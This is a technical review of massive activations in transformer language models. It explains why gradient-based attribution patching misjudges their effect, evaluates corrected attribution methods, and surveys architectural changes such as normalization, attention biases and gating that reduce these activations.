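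### Where along the path the change happens

One can also shrink both massive activations gradually and see when the normalized vector starts to move.

| Share of both activations removed | Actual movement of y | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 48.7 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 90.1 | 0.65 |

The linear estimate is accurate for a change of 5.5%, which is typical of mean ablation in LLaMA2-7B. When both massive activations have been reduced by 90%, the vector has made only about 6% of its total movement. Nearly all the rest happens as they fall to the size of the ordinary entries. The gradient is taken at the starting point, where the path is flat, so it contains almost no information about the end of the path.

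More refined local estimates don't solve the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient halfway between the old and new states, which reduces the error of the estimate for a whole-state patch to third order. This is a large improvement for small changes, but here the halfway point is still on the flat part of the path, and the gradient there predicts a movement of 2.6. Adding the second-order term to the original estimate gives about 1.3.

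Ali and colleagues propose a different correction, which treats the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant during the backward pass, so that the gradient no longer accounts for the rescaling. In the RMSNorm example, this raises the estimated movement for joint removal from 0.65 to 64. The new estimate includes the loss of the two large entries but still omits the growth of the remainder from 0.65 to 64, which is the other half of the change.

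They tested the correction on input words. Starting from a text of only placeholder tokens, they restored the words in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the model became confident of the right class. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the area under the confidence curve was 0.847 for ordinary gradient × activation, 0.907 with the LayerNorm correction, and 0.908 when they also treated the attention weights as constants. Treating only the attention weights as constants gave 0.855, so LayerNorm caused most of the error.

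In a model that classifies handwritten digits, the sum of the uncorrected scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output. These tests were on classifier inputs, so they don't show how well the corrected scores would rank massive activations inside a language model.

### Saturated attention

Softmax can add a further error. In a head with an attention sink, let p be the weight on the sink and x its score before the softmax, also called its logit. If the other scores stay fixed, the slope is

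∂p/∂x = p(1 − p)

When the sink's attention weight p is 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to the sink's score, p(1 − p), is only 0.0099. If removing the massive activations lowers the score by 10, the linear estimate of the change in weight is −10 · 0.0099 = −0.099. In fact, the odds p/(1 − p) fall by a factor of e¹⁰, from 99 to 0.0045, so the new weight is also about 0.0045. The actual change is therefore −0.986, about ten times the estimate.

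Kramár and colleagues identify this saturation as one of two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching. However, the direction of the error depends on the starting weight, even for the same drop of 10.

| Weight on the sink before | Actual change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.500 | −2.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.900 | −0.90 |
| 0.99 | −0.986 | −0.099 |
| 0.9999 | −0.688 | −0.001 |

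At a weight of 0.5, the linear estimate is five times too large and implies an impossible negative weight. It happens to be almost exact at 0.9 and becomes far too small only near 1. Li measured that Llama-3-8B places an average of about two thirds of its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token. That average may combine heads at 0.99 with heads at 0.3, so saturation probably makes the estimate understate the sink's effect in some heads and overstate it in others.

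The change in weight also determines the change in what the head adds to the residual stream. Write v_s for the sink's value vector and v̄ for the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The head's output is

p · v_s + (1 − p) · v̄

When the weight changes from p to p′, the output changes by (p′ − p)(v_s − v̄). If v_s is very short, as in the no-op explanation of sinks, this is close to (p − p′) · v̄. In the example with p = 0.99, the head goes from adding 1% of v̄ to adding more than 99% of it. The linear estimate predicts an increase to about 11%.

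The errors from RMSNorm and softmax multiply. With the query fixed, the sink's score is a linear function of its normalized vector y, so an error in the estimated movement of y carries over to the score. Suppose the score actually drops by 10 and the linear estimate through RMSNorm is 140 times too small. The estimated drop is then 0.07, and the estimated change in attention weight is −0.0007, about 1,400 times smaller than the actual change of −0.986. The factor of 140 compares the lengths of the estimated and actual movements of y. The ratio for a particular head's score could be higher or lower, depending on how its query and key matrix align with these movements.

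### The gradient of a learned constant

We can also treat the massive activation as if it were a bias parameter. Training adjusts a parameter until no small change to it reduces the loss. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameter, averaged over the training data, is zero. The parameter's average gradient × activation is therefore also zero, no matter how much the model depends on it.

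In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built a method for deleting unneeded weights on this fact. They start from the Taylor expansion of the loss E for a change δu in the weights:

δE = Σᵢ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} Hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for weight i and the Hᵢⱼ are its second derivatives. They assume that training has converged, which removes the first sum, and they also neglect the cross terms and the higher-order terms. Deleting weight k means δu_k = −u_k, so its estimated cost, which they call its saliency, is

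S_k = H_kk · u_k² / 2

A one-parameter model illustrates the argument. It outputs the same number b on every example, the correct answers are 8, 10 and 12, and the loss is half the squared error. The best value of b is 10.

| Correct answer | Gradient at b = 10 | First-order estimate of setting b to 0 | Actual increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | −20 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 12 | −2 | 20 | 70 |
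| Average | 0 | 0 | 50 |

On average, the first-order estimate is zero, but the actual increase in loss is 50. The second derivative is 1, so the saliency formula gives 10²/2 = 50, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

The argument applies only to the average over examples. Two of the three estimates are nonzero, and they cancel only because they have opposite signs. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel. Their method would give b a score of 13.3. Researchers also commonly use a logit difference on a few chosen prompts as their metric. Training didn't minimize that quantity, so its gradient need not vanish even on average.

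Developers also stop training large models before they reach an optimum. When Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, its perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5. Developers commonly apply weight decay too, which pulls weights towards zero during training. The weights then settle where the gradient of the loss balances this pull, so the gradient there is not zero.

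The most basic limit is that a massive activation isn't a parameter. The network computes it from weights that also affect other tokens. Some of those weights do come close to controlling it. In the step-up block, row k of the matrix W_down determines the update to feature dimension k and nothing else. If training has converged without weight decay, making this row slightly larger or smaller can't reduce the loss, so

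average over the training data of Σₜ F(yₜ)_k · ∂L/∂h_{t,k} = 0

where t runs over the token positions, L is the training loss, F(yₜ)_k is the block's update in dimension k and h_{t,k} is the hidden state just after it. Each term is the gradient × activation score of the update at one token.

The update is in the thousands at a massive-activation token and small at an ordinary token. But a text has far more ordinary tokens, and RMSNorm shrinks their gradients much less. The condition requires only that the scores of the massive-activation tokens balance those of all the ordinary tokens on average, so it makes a large average score for the massive activation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

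Even where the first-order term vanishes, the second-order term may be a poor substitute. Le Cun and colleagues tested their formula on a handwritten-digit network with 2,578 parameters. The formula predicted the rise in loss well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that, the actual loss was higher than predicted, partly because higher-order terms matter more when the deleted parameters are large. Massive activations are an extreme example, with a second-order estimate of 1.3 for a movement of 90.

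### What a near-zero score can mean

A defender of attribution patching could accept this analysis and still argue that the low score is correct. Researchers mostly use the method to find out why a model treats two prompts differently, and a value that is the same on both can't explain the difference. An ordinary bias parameter would also score near zero, and if the method listed every such constant, the few components that do distinguish the prompts would be harder to find.

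This defence works for patching between prompts and for mean ablation, but not when a researcher uses gradient × activation to decide what a model can do without, as in pruning. The replacement value is then zero, and setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero makes the model's performance collapse.

The two uses are easy to confuse when searching for circuits. A researcher may select the components with the highest scores and then test the circuit by removing everything else. If the researcher replaces the removed components' values with their averages or their values from another prompt, the massive activations stay close to their usual values, so leaving them out of the circuit does no harm. If the researcher sets the removed components to zero, the circuit may fail even though it includes every component that distinguishes the two prompts.

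## Measured gradients and attribution scores

RMSNorm passes back less gradient when the hidden state has a large norm, but the gradient that reaches the hidden state also depends on how much arrives at the normalized vector. Chen and colleagues measured both effects in four pretrained models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B) and in Llama-style models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters that they trained.

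### The gradient sink

They computed the gradient of the training loss at the normalized input of each attention block, and compared its length at the first token with its average length at the next 31 tokens:

R = ‖∇L at y₀‖ / (mean of ‖∇L at yₜ‖ for t = 1 to 31)

Here yₜ is the normalized vector at position t and L is the loss. A token with a large R is a gradient sink. For the first token, the median of R is typically between 10 and 100, both in the pretrained models and in the researchers' own, and it is 40.3 in their model with 0.3 billion parameters. The first token's early position can't explain its large R, because nearly as many later tokens can attend to each of the other 31 tokens as to the first.

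The attention sink can explain it. A head's output at position t is the sum of the value vectors v_s, weighted by the attention a_ts that token t places on token s. The gradient that reaches v_s is therefore

∇L at v_s = Σ_{t ≥ s} a_ts g_t

where g_t is the gradient at the head's output at position t. Suppose that 2,000 later tokens each place 60% of their attention on the first token. If their gradients all have the same length and direction, the first token receives 1,200 times as much gradient as any one of them has. If the directions are unrelated, the sum is only about 27 times as long as one gradient, because √(2,000 · 0.6²) is about 27.

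The gradient reaches y₀ through the token's value, key and query. Chen and colleagues found that the value gradient has a sharp peak at the first token and the key gradient has a smaller one. The query gradient has no peak, and it is exactly zero at the first token because that token's query has no effect on its output.

### Where the gradient becomes small

For each attention block, Chen and colleagues followed the gradient through three points. Write g₁ for the gradient just after the block's update joins the residual stream, g₂ for the gradient at the block's normalized input, and g₃ for what remains of g₂ after it has passed back through RMSNorm. Their three ratios are

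Bloat = ‖g₂‖ / ‖g₁‖

Compress = ‖g₃‖ / ‖g₂‖

Change = ‖g₁ + g₃‖ / ‖g₁‖

Bloat measures how much the attention computation amplifies the gradient in the backward pass, and Compress measures how much of that gradient remains after passing back through RMSNorm. Change compares the residual stream's gradient before and after the whole block. If Bloat is 100 and Compress is 0.001, g₃ is a tenth as long as g₁, so Change must lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

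Bloat is extreme and Compress is smallest where activations are largest, which is almost always at the first token. Change stays close to 1 in most layers. In the feed-forward blocks, Bloat at the first token is much less exceptional, but Compress also falls as the activations grow. Qwen3-8B fits this pattern less closely than the other pretrained models.

A massive-activation token's gradient is unusually large at the normalized input, but backpropagating through RMSNorm removes most of it. Whether the gradient is tiny therefore depends on where it is measured. The ratios don't show how residual-stream gradients compare between tokens, because each ratio compares two points at the same token.

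In the LLaMA2-7B example above, RMSNorm passed back 99 times less gradient at the first token than at an ordinary one. If the gradient arriving at RMSNorm is 40 times larger at the first token, the gradient that reaches the residual stream there is about 40% as large as at an ordinary token. This rough estimate combines figures from different models, but it suggests that the residual-stream gradient may be only moderately smaller at the first token.

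The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 5,500 times the size of a typical entry in an ordinary hidden state. With a gradient 40% as large as the typical entry's, its gradient × activation score would be about 2,200 times the typical score, which could put it near the top of a ranking. Along the path through RMSNorm, the gradient is perpendicular to the hidden state, so the second massive activation at the same token would have a score of nearly equal size and opposite sign. The measured gradients therefore make it less likely that gradient × activation underrates a single massive activation, but the total score for the whole token would still be low.

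### From training gradients to attribution scores

Chen and colleagues measured the training signal, which differs from an attribution score in ways that could change these numbers. For the pretrained models, they used 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At each position, they combined the gradients from all the sequences before taking the length of the combined gradient.

Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel in such a sum. An ordinary position holds a different token in each sequence, so its gradients may have little in common, and 512 unrelated vectors of equal length add up to a vector only about 23 times as long as one of them. A massive-activation token has almost the same normalized vector in every sequence, so its gradients may agree more. If they agreed perfectly, their sum would be 512 times as long as one of them, and an R of 40 over the batch would then correspond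 to less than 2 on a single text. If the first token's gradients instead cancel more than those of other tokens, R on a single text would be higher than the measured value.

The training loss also sums the prediction errors at every position, while an attribution metric usually depends only on the prediction after the last token. The first token's hidden state after the final layer can't affect that prediction, so its gradient there is zero. In earlier layers, its gradient comes only through later tokens' attention to it. The finding that Change stays near 1 may therefore not hold for attribution scores.

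The size of the gradient sink is also hard to reconcile with the argument that training drives the average gradient of a learned constant to zero. Value vectors come from v_t = W_V y_t, so the gradient of the loss with respect to column j of W_V is

Σₜ y_{t,j} · (∇L at v_t)

If training has converged without weight decay, this sum is zero on average over the training data. For a dimension with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, y_{t,j} is about 55 at the first token, whereas the entries of a normalized vector have a root mean square of 1. The first token's value gradient therefore has much more weight in this sum than any other token's. Chen and colleagues found this gradient to be larger than any other token's, although one would expect it to be small on average unless many ordinary tokens balance it.

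This result doesn't refute the argument, because a gradient from one batch can be large even when the average over all the training data is close to zero. The models that Chen and colleagues trained also used weight decay and saw at most about 26 billion tokens, so they had probably not converged. For the pretrained models, the test data may differ from the original training data. But the result shows that one can't assume the gradient is near zero for a given model and batch just because training has finished.

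*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) offers some evidence for the argument. McCann used attribution patching to predict how the loss would change if he replaced a component's activations with their mean. In five small transformers trained to check nested brackets, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation was 0.05, and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small. McCann attributes this to near-convergence, where the gradient is small and noisy and the loss curves upwards. The Pythia test covered only eight short sequences and six components, which were the model's six whole layers rather than massive activations.

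### Attribution patching against real patching

Other tests compare attribution patching with exact patching between two prompts. Kramár and colleagues ran one in the language model Pythia-12B, with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each position as a separate component, and ranked the components by true effect and by estimated effect. Many components with a large true effect ranked low in the estimate. These false negatives were mostly queries and keys, and many of them substantially changed the attention weights when replaced, as one would expect from saturated attention.

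Their correction computes the softmax exactly. It recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key, then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. It still treats the rest of the network as linear. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In the Barcelona example, the correction accounts for most of the reduction in false negatives.

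The other cause they identify is cancellation. Suppose a component affects the output by +1.00 directly and by −0.95 through later layers, for a true total of 0.05. If the linear estimate overestimates the size of the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It then averages the absolute scores, so if two effects cancel in the complete network, one can still raise the average when the other is removed. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP*.

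Only a small minority of the important components were false negatives, and AtP* found important components with less compute than the alternatives tested. However, every prompt in the single-pair tests opens with the same beginning-of-sequence token, so the true and estimated effects at that token are both zero. These tests therefore provide no evidence about removing massive activations at the first token, though some of the saturated queries may have attended to it.

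Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The R² between estimated and true effects was only 0.27. For the connections with the largest overestimates, they moved the activation gradually from one prompt's value to the other's. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a linear estimate based on the gradient at the starting point was too large.

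They also report a best-fit slope of 0.531 and take it to mean that attribution patching roughly doubles the apparent size of effects. The slope is weak evidence for this. An R² of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would give a slope of 0.52 anyway in an ordinary least-squares fit. The curves for individual connections are better evidence of overestimation. Despite the poor fit, the attribution scores recovered known circuits better overall than the slower method used for comparison, so inaccurate scores can still give a useful ranking.

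Zhang and Wang report the opposite error for head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2. This head has the seventh-largest true effect in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, but attribution patching underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. They trace most such errors to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the nonlinearity nearest the component. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

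This is compatible with the success of the softmax correction because the components are different. A query or key feeds directly into a softmax, so correcting that one step can help a lot. The outputs of heads and feed-forward neurons join the residual stream and reach many later nonlinear steps. A massive activation is more like these outputs, because every block after the step-up reads from the same residual stream.

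### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient at the starting point with an average along the straight path from the old value a to the new value a′:

(a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

With enough points on the path, this equals the exact effect, M(a′) − M(a). The estimate includes the gradient at the end of the path, where a massive activation has fallen to the size of the ordinary entries.

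The number of points needed depends on how suddenly the output changes. The table applies the method to the example hidden state with massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507 and a remainder of length 30. The points are the midpoints of equal steps.

| Points on the path | Estimated movement of y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 32 | 75 |
| 100 | 92 |
| exact | 90 |

With 10 points, the estimate is a third of the true movement because a coarse grid places few points near the end of the path.

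The first row is Tanyel and Ayvaz's midpoint gradient. Before any training, they use it to predict the largest effect that patching a single direction of the hidden state could have.

In ordinary use, integrated gradients improves on a single gradient. McCann's correlation for Pythia-70m rose from 0.05 to 0.98 with 32 points, but this mainly confirms that his calculation works, since the method gives the exact effect by construction. Of the gradient methods tried in *GrAInS* (2025), integrated gradients gave the most reliable scores for influential input tokens, both in language models and in models that also handle images.

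Zhang and Wang compared gradient attribution with a second-order correction, which adds the curvature of the metric along the direction of the patch. They also divided the patch into five steps and applied the correction to each step. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. One task is to identify who receives an object, and the other tests factual knowledge.

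| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recipient | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

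The correction works well for three of these five cases. In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step more than doubles the error because the change in activation is too large. In the same model, integrated gradients still has an error of about 18% with 35 points, although it should approach the exact effect. Either the output changes within a stretch of the path narrower than the gaps between points, or the score and the patch differ in some other way.

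Zhang and Wang also tested replacing components' values with zero. Across this and two other kinds of replacement, the second-order correction reduced the error by roughly 78 to 90% in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-1B. The zero-replacement test is the closest of their tests to zero ablation of a massive activation, but it covers the models' components in general, most of which have values of ordinary size.

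Their reliability score may be more useful here than their correction. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, and they treat a component as suspect if its score exceeds 0.3. For joint removal in the example above, the two are about equal in size, so the score would be about 1 for a metric that depends linearly on y. The method would flag the massive activations, but the corrected estimate would still be about 70 times too small.

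Checking a suspect component with exact patching takes less compute than using the second-order correction or integrated gradients. Exact patching needs one forward pass. The second-order correction needs at least one extra backward pass for each component, and Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Integrated gradients for a single component needs a backward pass at every interpolation point.

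Researchers therefore often use a version that scores all components at once, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes EAP-IG as averaging the gradients over points on a path between the two prompts' inputs, then multiplying the average by each component's change in activation. When both prompts open with the same token, the first token's massive activations stay the same at every point and again score zero. Even if researchers replaced the change with −a to estimate zero ablation, the average would contain only gradients at the activation's usual value. Averaging helps at this token only if the activation itself changes along the path.

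### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation changes the backward pass instead of computing it at more points. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to patching by multiplying the change in activation by a coefficient that comes from modified rules for each kind of layer. The normalization rule, proposed by Ali and colleagues, holds the divisor constant, and another rule holds the attention weights constant. The method needs no more passes than attribution patching.

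On 100 prompt pairs from the recipient task, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, while RelP had 0.956. RelP also did better in the other GPT-2 sizes and in Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 models. The gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, where each component is a whole vector and each patch makes a large change. But the two prompts in a pair differ only in the order of the names, so the first token and its massive activations are the same in both, and this test too leaves those activations out.

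The rules would have opposite effects on a massive activation. Holding the divisor constant greatly raises the estimated movement, as calculated earlier, while holding the attention weights constant removes the route through the keys. If the activation matters because it gives the sink its key and so absorbs spare attention, RelP omits that effect. It would include only the contribution of the sink's value vector, which may be very small because that vector is often short. RelP should do better if the massive activation acts as a bias through the value vector.

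AttnLRP, a related set of rules for transformers, also passes relevance through the softmax, so it could assign some relevance to the key. But it approximates the softmax locally, so its scores could still be wrong when a head is saturated.

The improved methods can also disagree with each other, even if they agree better with exact patching on one task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Of all the heads and feed-forward blocks that either method selected for a task, both selected 23%. By comparison, circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

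Li and Subramani then zeroed the components of each circuit. For EAP-IG, a task lost almost as much accuracy when they removed another task's circuit as when they removed its own. Massive activations may be one reason, because zeroing a whole feed-forward block could prevent them from forming and damage every task. They are unlikely to be the main reason, however, since mean ablation should affect them less and it led to the same conclusions.

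### Checking by exact patching

Kramár and colleagues propose a way to look for important components that were ranked too low to be checked by exact patching. They patch the remaining components in random sets and compare the results from sets that include a given component with the results from sets that don't. If effects roughly add up, this gives a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect without a separate run for every component.

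The assumption that effects add up is doubtful for zero ablation of massive activations, because the ordinary entries dominate only when both massive activations at a token are zeroed. Small random sets of activations would rarely include both. Large sets would include both more often, but zeroing thousands of other activations at the same time could do enough damage to make the pair's effect hard to see. Treating all the massive activations in a text as one component avoids this problem if the researcher knows where they are.

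In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang use a small number of exact patches to learn the typical errors of attribution patching, then correct other estimates on the same prompt or on new ones. Massive activations are so few that a random sample would probably miss them, and errors at ordinary components may not predict theirs. But in LLaMA2-13B massive activations always appear at the first token, so a researcher might be able to measure the error there on one text and reuse it on others.

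### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared gradient and ablation scores for massive-activation tokens, though the experiment would be small. LLaMA2-7B is a natural choice because the positions and dimensions of its massive activations are known, and zeroing them makes its performance collapse. OPT-6.7B would be a useful contrast because zeroing its massive activations hardly changes its predictions, so low scores there would be correct.

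The experimenter would take about 100 texts and work with the output of layer 2, where the massive activations first appear in LLaMA2-7B. The components would be each massive activation alone, the pair at each token, all four together, and the complete vector at every position. The experimenter would also test a random sample of 1,000 ordinary activations for comparison, which would take about 17 minutes per text at one forward pass a second. Testing every activation exactly isn't practical, because a 100-token text has 409,600 of them at this layer, which would take almost five days at the same rate.

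Each component needs several replacement values:

- zero, where the first-order estimate should fail if the analysis is right
- the average over texts, where the estimate and the true effect should both be small
- the value that an ordinary token has in the same dimension, which tests whether zero itself is the problem
- reductions of 50%, 90% and 99%, which would locate the point where damage begins.

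For every replacement, the experimenter would compare the exact change in the metric with the first-order estimate, both in size and in rank. Suitable metrics include the next-token loss and the logit difference on prompts with a known answer. The divergence between the altered and intact models' predictions is unsuitable because, as Syed and colleagues point out, it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero for every component and attribution patching necessarily fails. The experimenter would also average the scores over texts in two ways, once keeping the signs and once taking absolute values first, because the stationarity argument applies only to the signed average.

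Recording the gradient for each text separately, both at the normalized input and on the residual stream, would show whether the gradient sink also appears outside a batch. If the massive activations rank near the top when scored individually but their joint score is close to zero, the method would fail only for whole vectors and groups, and scoring single entries would be enough to find them. If they rank low even when scored individually, yet zeroing them causes the collapse, they would be false negatives for single entries too.

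## Training experiments: removing the need for massive activations

Ablation may overstate how much a transformer needs massive activations, because it removes them after training has adapted every later layer to them. Training a new model avoids this problem. Researchers can change the architecture to provide another way to perform the function they think massive activations serve, then check whether the new model still forms them.

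The comparison is fair only if the new model performs as well as the old one, because a model that learns less may also form smaller activations. For example, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with different attention head sizes. With 8 dimensions per head instead of 128, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 291, but perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3.

### Explicit biases in GPT-2

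Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that massive activations supply attention with a bias. They gave each head a learned key k′ and a learned value v′, which work like one extra token that every position can attend to:

output = softmax( Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d_h ) · [V ; v′ᵀ]

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the real tokens, and d_h is the number of entries in a key. The brackets add k′ as one more key and v′ as one more value. If a token gives k′ a share p′ of its attention, the softmax divides the remaining 1 − p′ among the real tokens in the usual proportions, so

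output = (1 − p′) · (ordinary attention output) + p′ · v′

The extra pair can serve as a no-op when v′ is very short, because a large p′ then turns the head off, or as a bias when v′ is longer, because the head then adds a fixed vector.

The experiment compared three GPT-2 models, each trained for 50,000 steps: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the extra key k′ and value v′. All three scored 3.04 on held-out web text. The paper labels this figure perplexity, but it is probably the loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21. Massive activations formed in the standard model and the sink-token model, but not in the model with k′ and v′, where most of the attention went to k′, even in the first layer.

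The sink token probably fails to remove massive activations because it passes through the same layers as any other token. The model still has to make the token's hidden state nearly constant to give it a constant key in every layer, and it does this with massive activations. By contrast, k′ and v′ give each head a key and a value directly. Register tokens in vision transformers resemble the sink token, since the massive activations in DINOv2 ViT-G moved into a register instead of disappearing.

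Sun and colleagues also tried three other kinds of bias in GPT-2, and massive activations formed with all of them:

- k′ and v′ fixed at zero, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax
- a learned term in the attention scores that depends only on the positions of the two tokens
- a learned constant v′ added to the output of every head.

The last of these is an ordinary bias on the attention output, so its failure suggests that massive activations do more than add a constant vector. In the version that worked, unlike the other three, the current token's query directly determines how much attention goes to the constant. Sun and colleagues did not report a version with a learned k′ and a v′ fixed at zero. That test would show whether the value matters.

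### The same biases in a Llama-style model

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and with a Llama-style model of about 1 billion parameters, which they trained on 100 billion tokens. In GPT-2, the biases again shrank the largest activations, but throughout training the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The original finding of equal performance was based on a single validation score, which may not have reflected such a difference.

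In the Llama-style model, the biases did not lower the largest activation. The table also includes weight rescaling (Target Variance Rescaling), which holds the spread of the weights near a target during training, and DynamicTanh, which replaces each RMSNorm with a function that squashes every entry separately.

| Change to the 1B model | Largest activation | Median | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
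| none | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| k′ and v′ | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| k′ and v′, weight rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| DynamicTanh, weight rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The biases also raised the median, so the ratio of the largest activation to the median fell from about 1,800 to about 490. That is below the usual threshold of 1,000 for a massive activation, but Owen and colleagues treat the method as a failure because the largest activation itself did not shrink. Weight rescaling makes the largest activation six times smaller, but it also lowers the median, so the ratio stays above 1,000.

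In the Llama-style model's attention maps, attention concentrated on the biases' extra key from layer 3 to layer 6, then returned to the beginning-of-sequence token, the model's ordinary sink. Owen and colleagues do not explain why. Their two models differ in size, training data and architecture, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

### Changing the normalization

Sun and colleagues (2026) changed one component at a time in a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They first replaced the feed-forward block, where massive activations usually originate. The largest activation still reached 688 with a single linear layer in its place and 637 with more attention, but it grew over several layers instead of appearing in one step. The quadratic amplification in the step-up block is therefore an efficient way to create large values, but the model can build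 them up without it.

Changing the normalization had a much larger effect. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads with a sink at the first token.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| sandwich norm with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

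Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block:

h_next = h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h)))

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, normalizing a block's output keeps every entry of its update to at most √4096 = 64 in magnitude before the learned gains apply, so a single block can't add a value in the thousands unless a gain is very large. The QKNorm version keeps this normalization at the end of the block but normalizes only the queries and keys on the way in. DynamicTanh computes tanh(αx) for each entry x, with a learned α. Because it doesn't divide by the length of the vector, one huge entry can't shrink the others.

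All three models predict text at least as well as the standard model and have about as many attention sinks or more, so sinks don't require activations in the thousands. The first token is still the sink in the DynamicTanh model, but Sun and colleagues don't establish how the model distinguishes it from other tokens.

It is less clear whether these models are free of massive activations. Two of the three peaks are above 100, and Sun and colleagues report no medians to compare them with. Models in wide use also show that normalizing a block's output does not always prevent massive activations. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models normalize before and after each block, yet Owen and colleagues found massive activations in all of them. Some values in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, which is too large for a common 16-bit number format. However, OLMo-2-1124-7B, the only model in their survey without massive activations,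 normalizes its block outputs, queries and keys, much like the version that peaked at 92.

### Gated attention

Gated attention also removes most of the sinks. A gate multiplies a head's output by a factor, so the model can reduce that output without directing the head's attention to any particular token. Sun and colleagues compared gates that depend on the token's current hidden state with gates that don't.

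| Gate depends on | One factor per | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current hidden state | output entry | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| current hidden state | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| current hidden state | token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| nothing (fixed after training) | output entry | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| nothing (fixed after training) | head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
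| position only | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| original token only | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate that responds to the current context. This supports the no-op explanation. It also fits the GPT-2 results, because when v′ is short, the factor 1 − p′ in the formula for explicit biases is a gate controlled by the query. The biases that failed in GPT-2 lacked that direct control, as do the fixed gates in these experiments.

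Together, these experiments suggest that transformers don't need massive activations to predict text. LLaMA2-7B collapses without them because its later layers learned to work with them. A model that normalizes differently, or has another way to reduce the output of its attention heads, can learn to predict text equally well with much smaller activations.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested whether massive activations form because one residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer. Its architecture used two streams, one that blocks could overwrite and a protected one from which the model read its prediction. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters still developed massive activations at the first token in the protected stream, which Vemula takes as a sign that they serve a function. This result can be reconciled with the others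 if sharing a stream was never the cause. Separating the streams changes where the model keeps its answer, but it doesn't by itself give the attention heads a new way to turn off.

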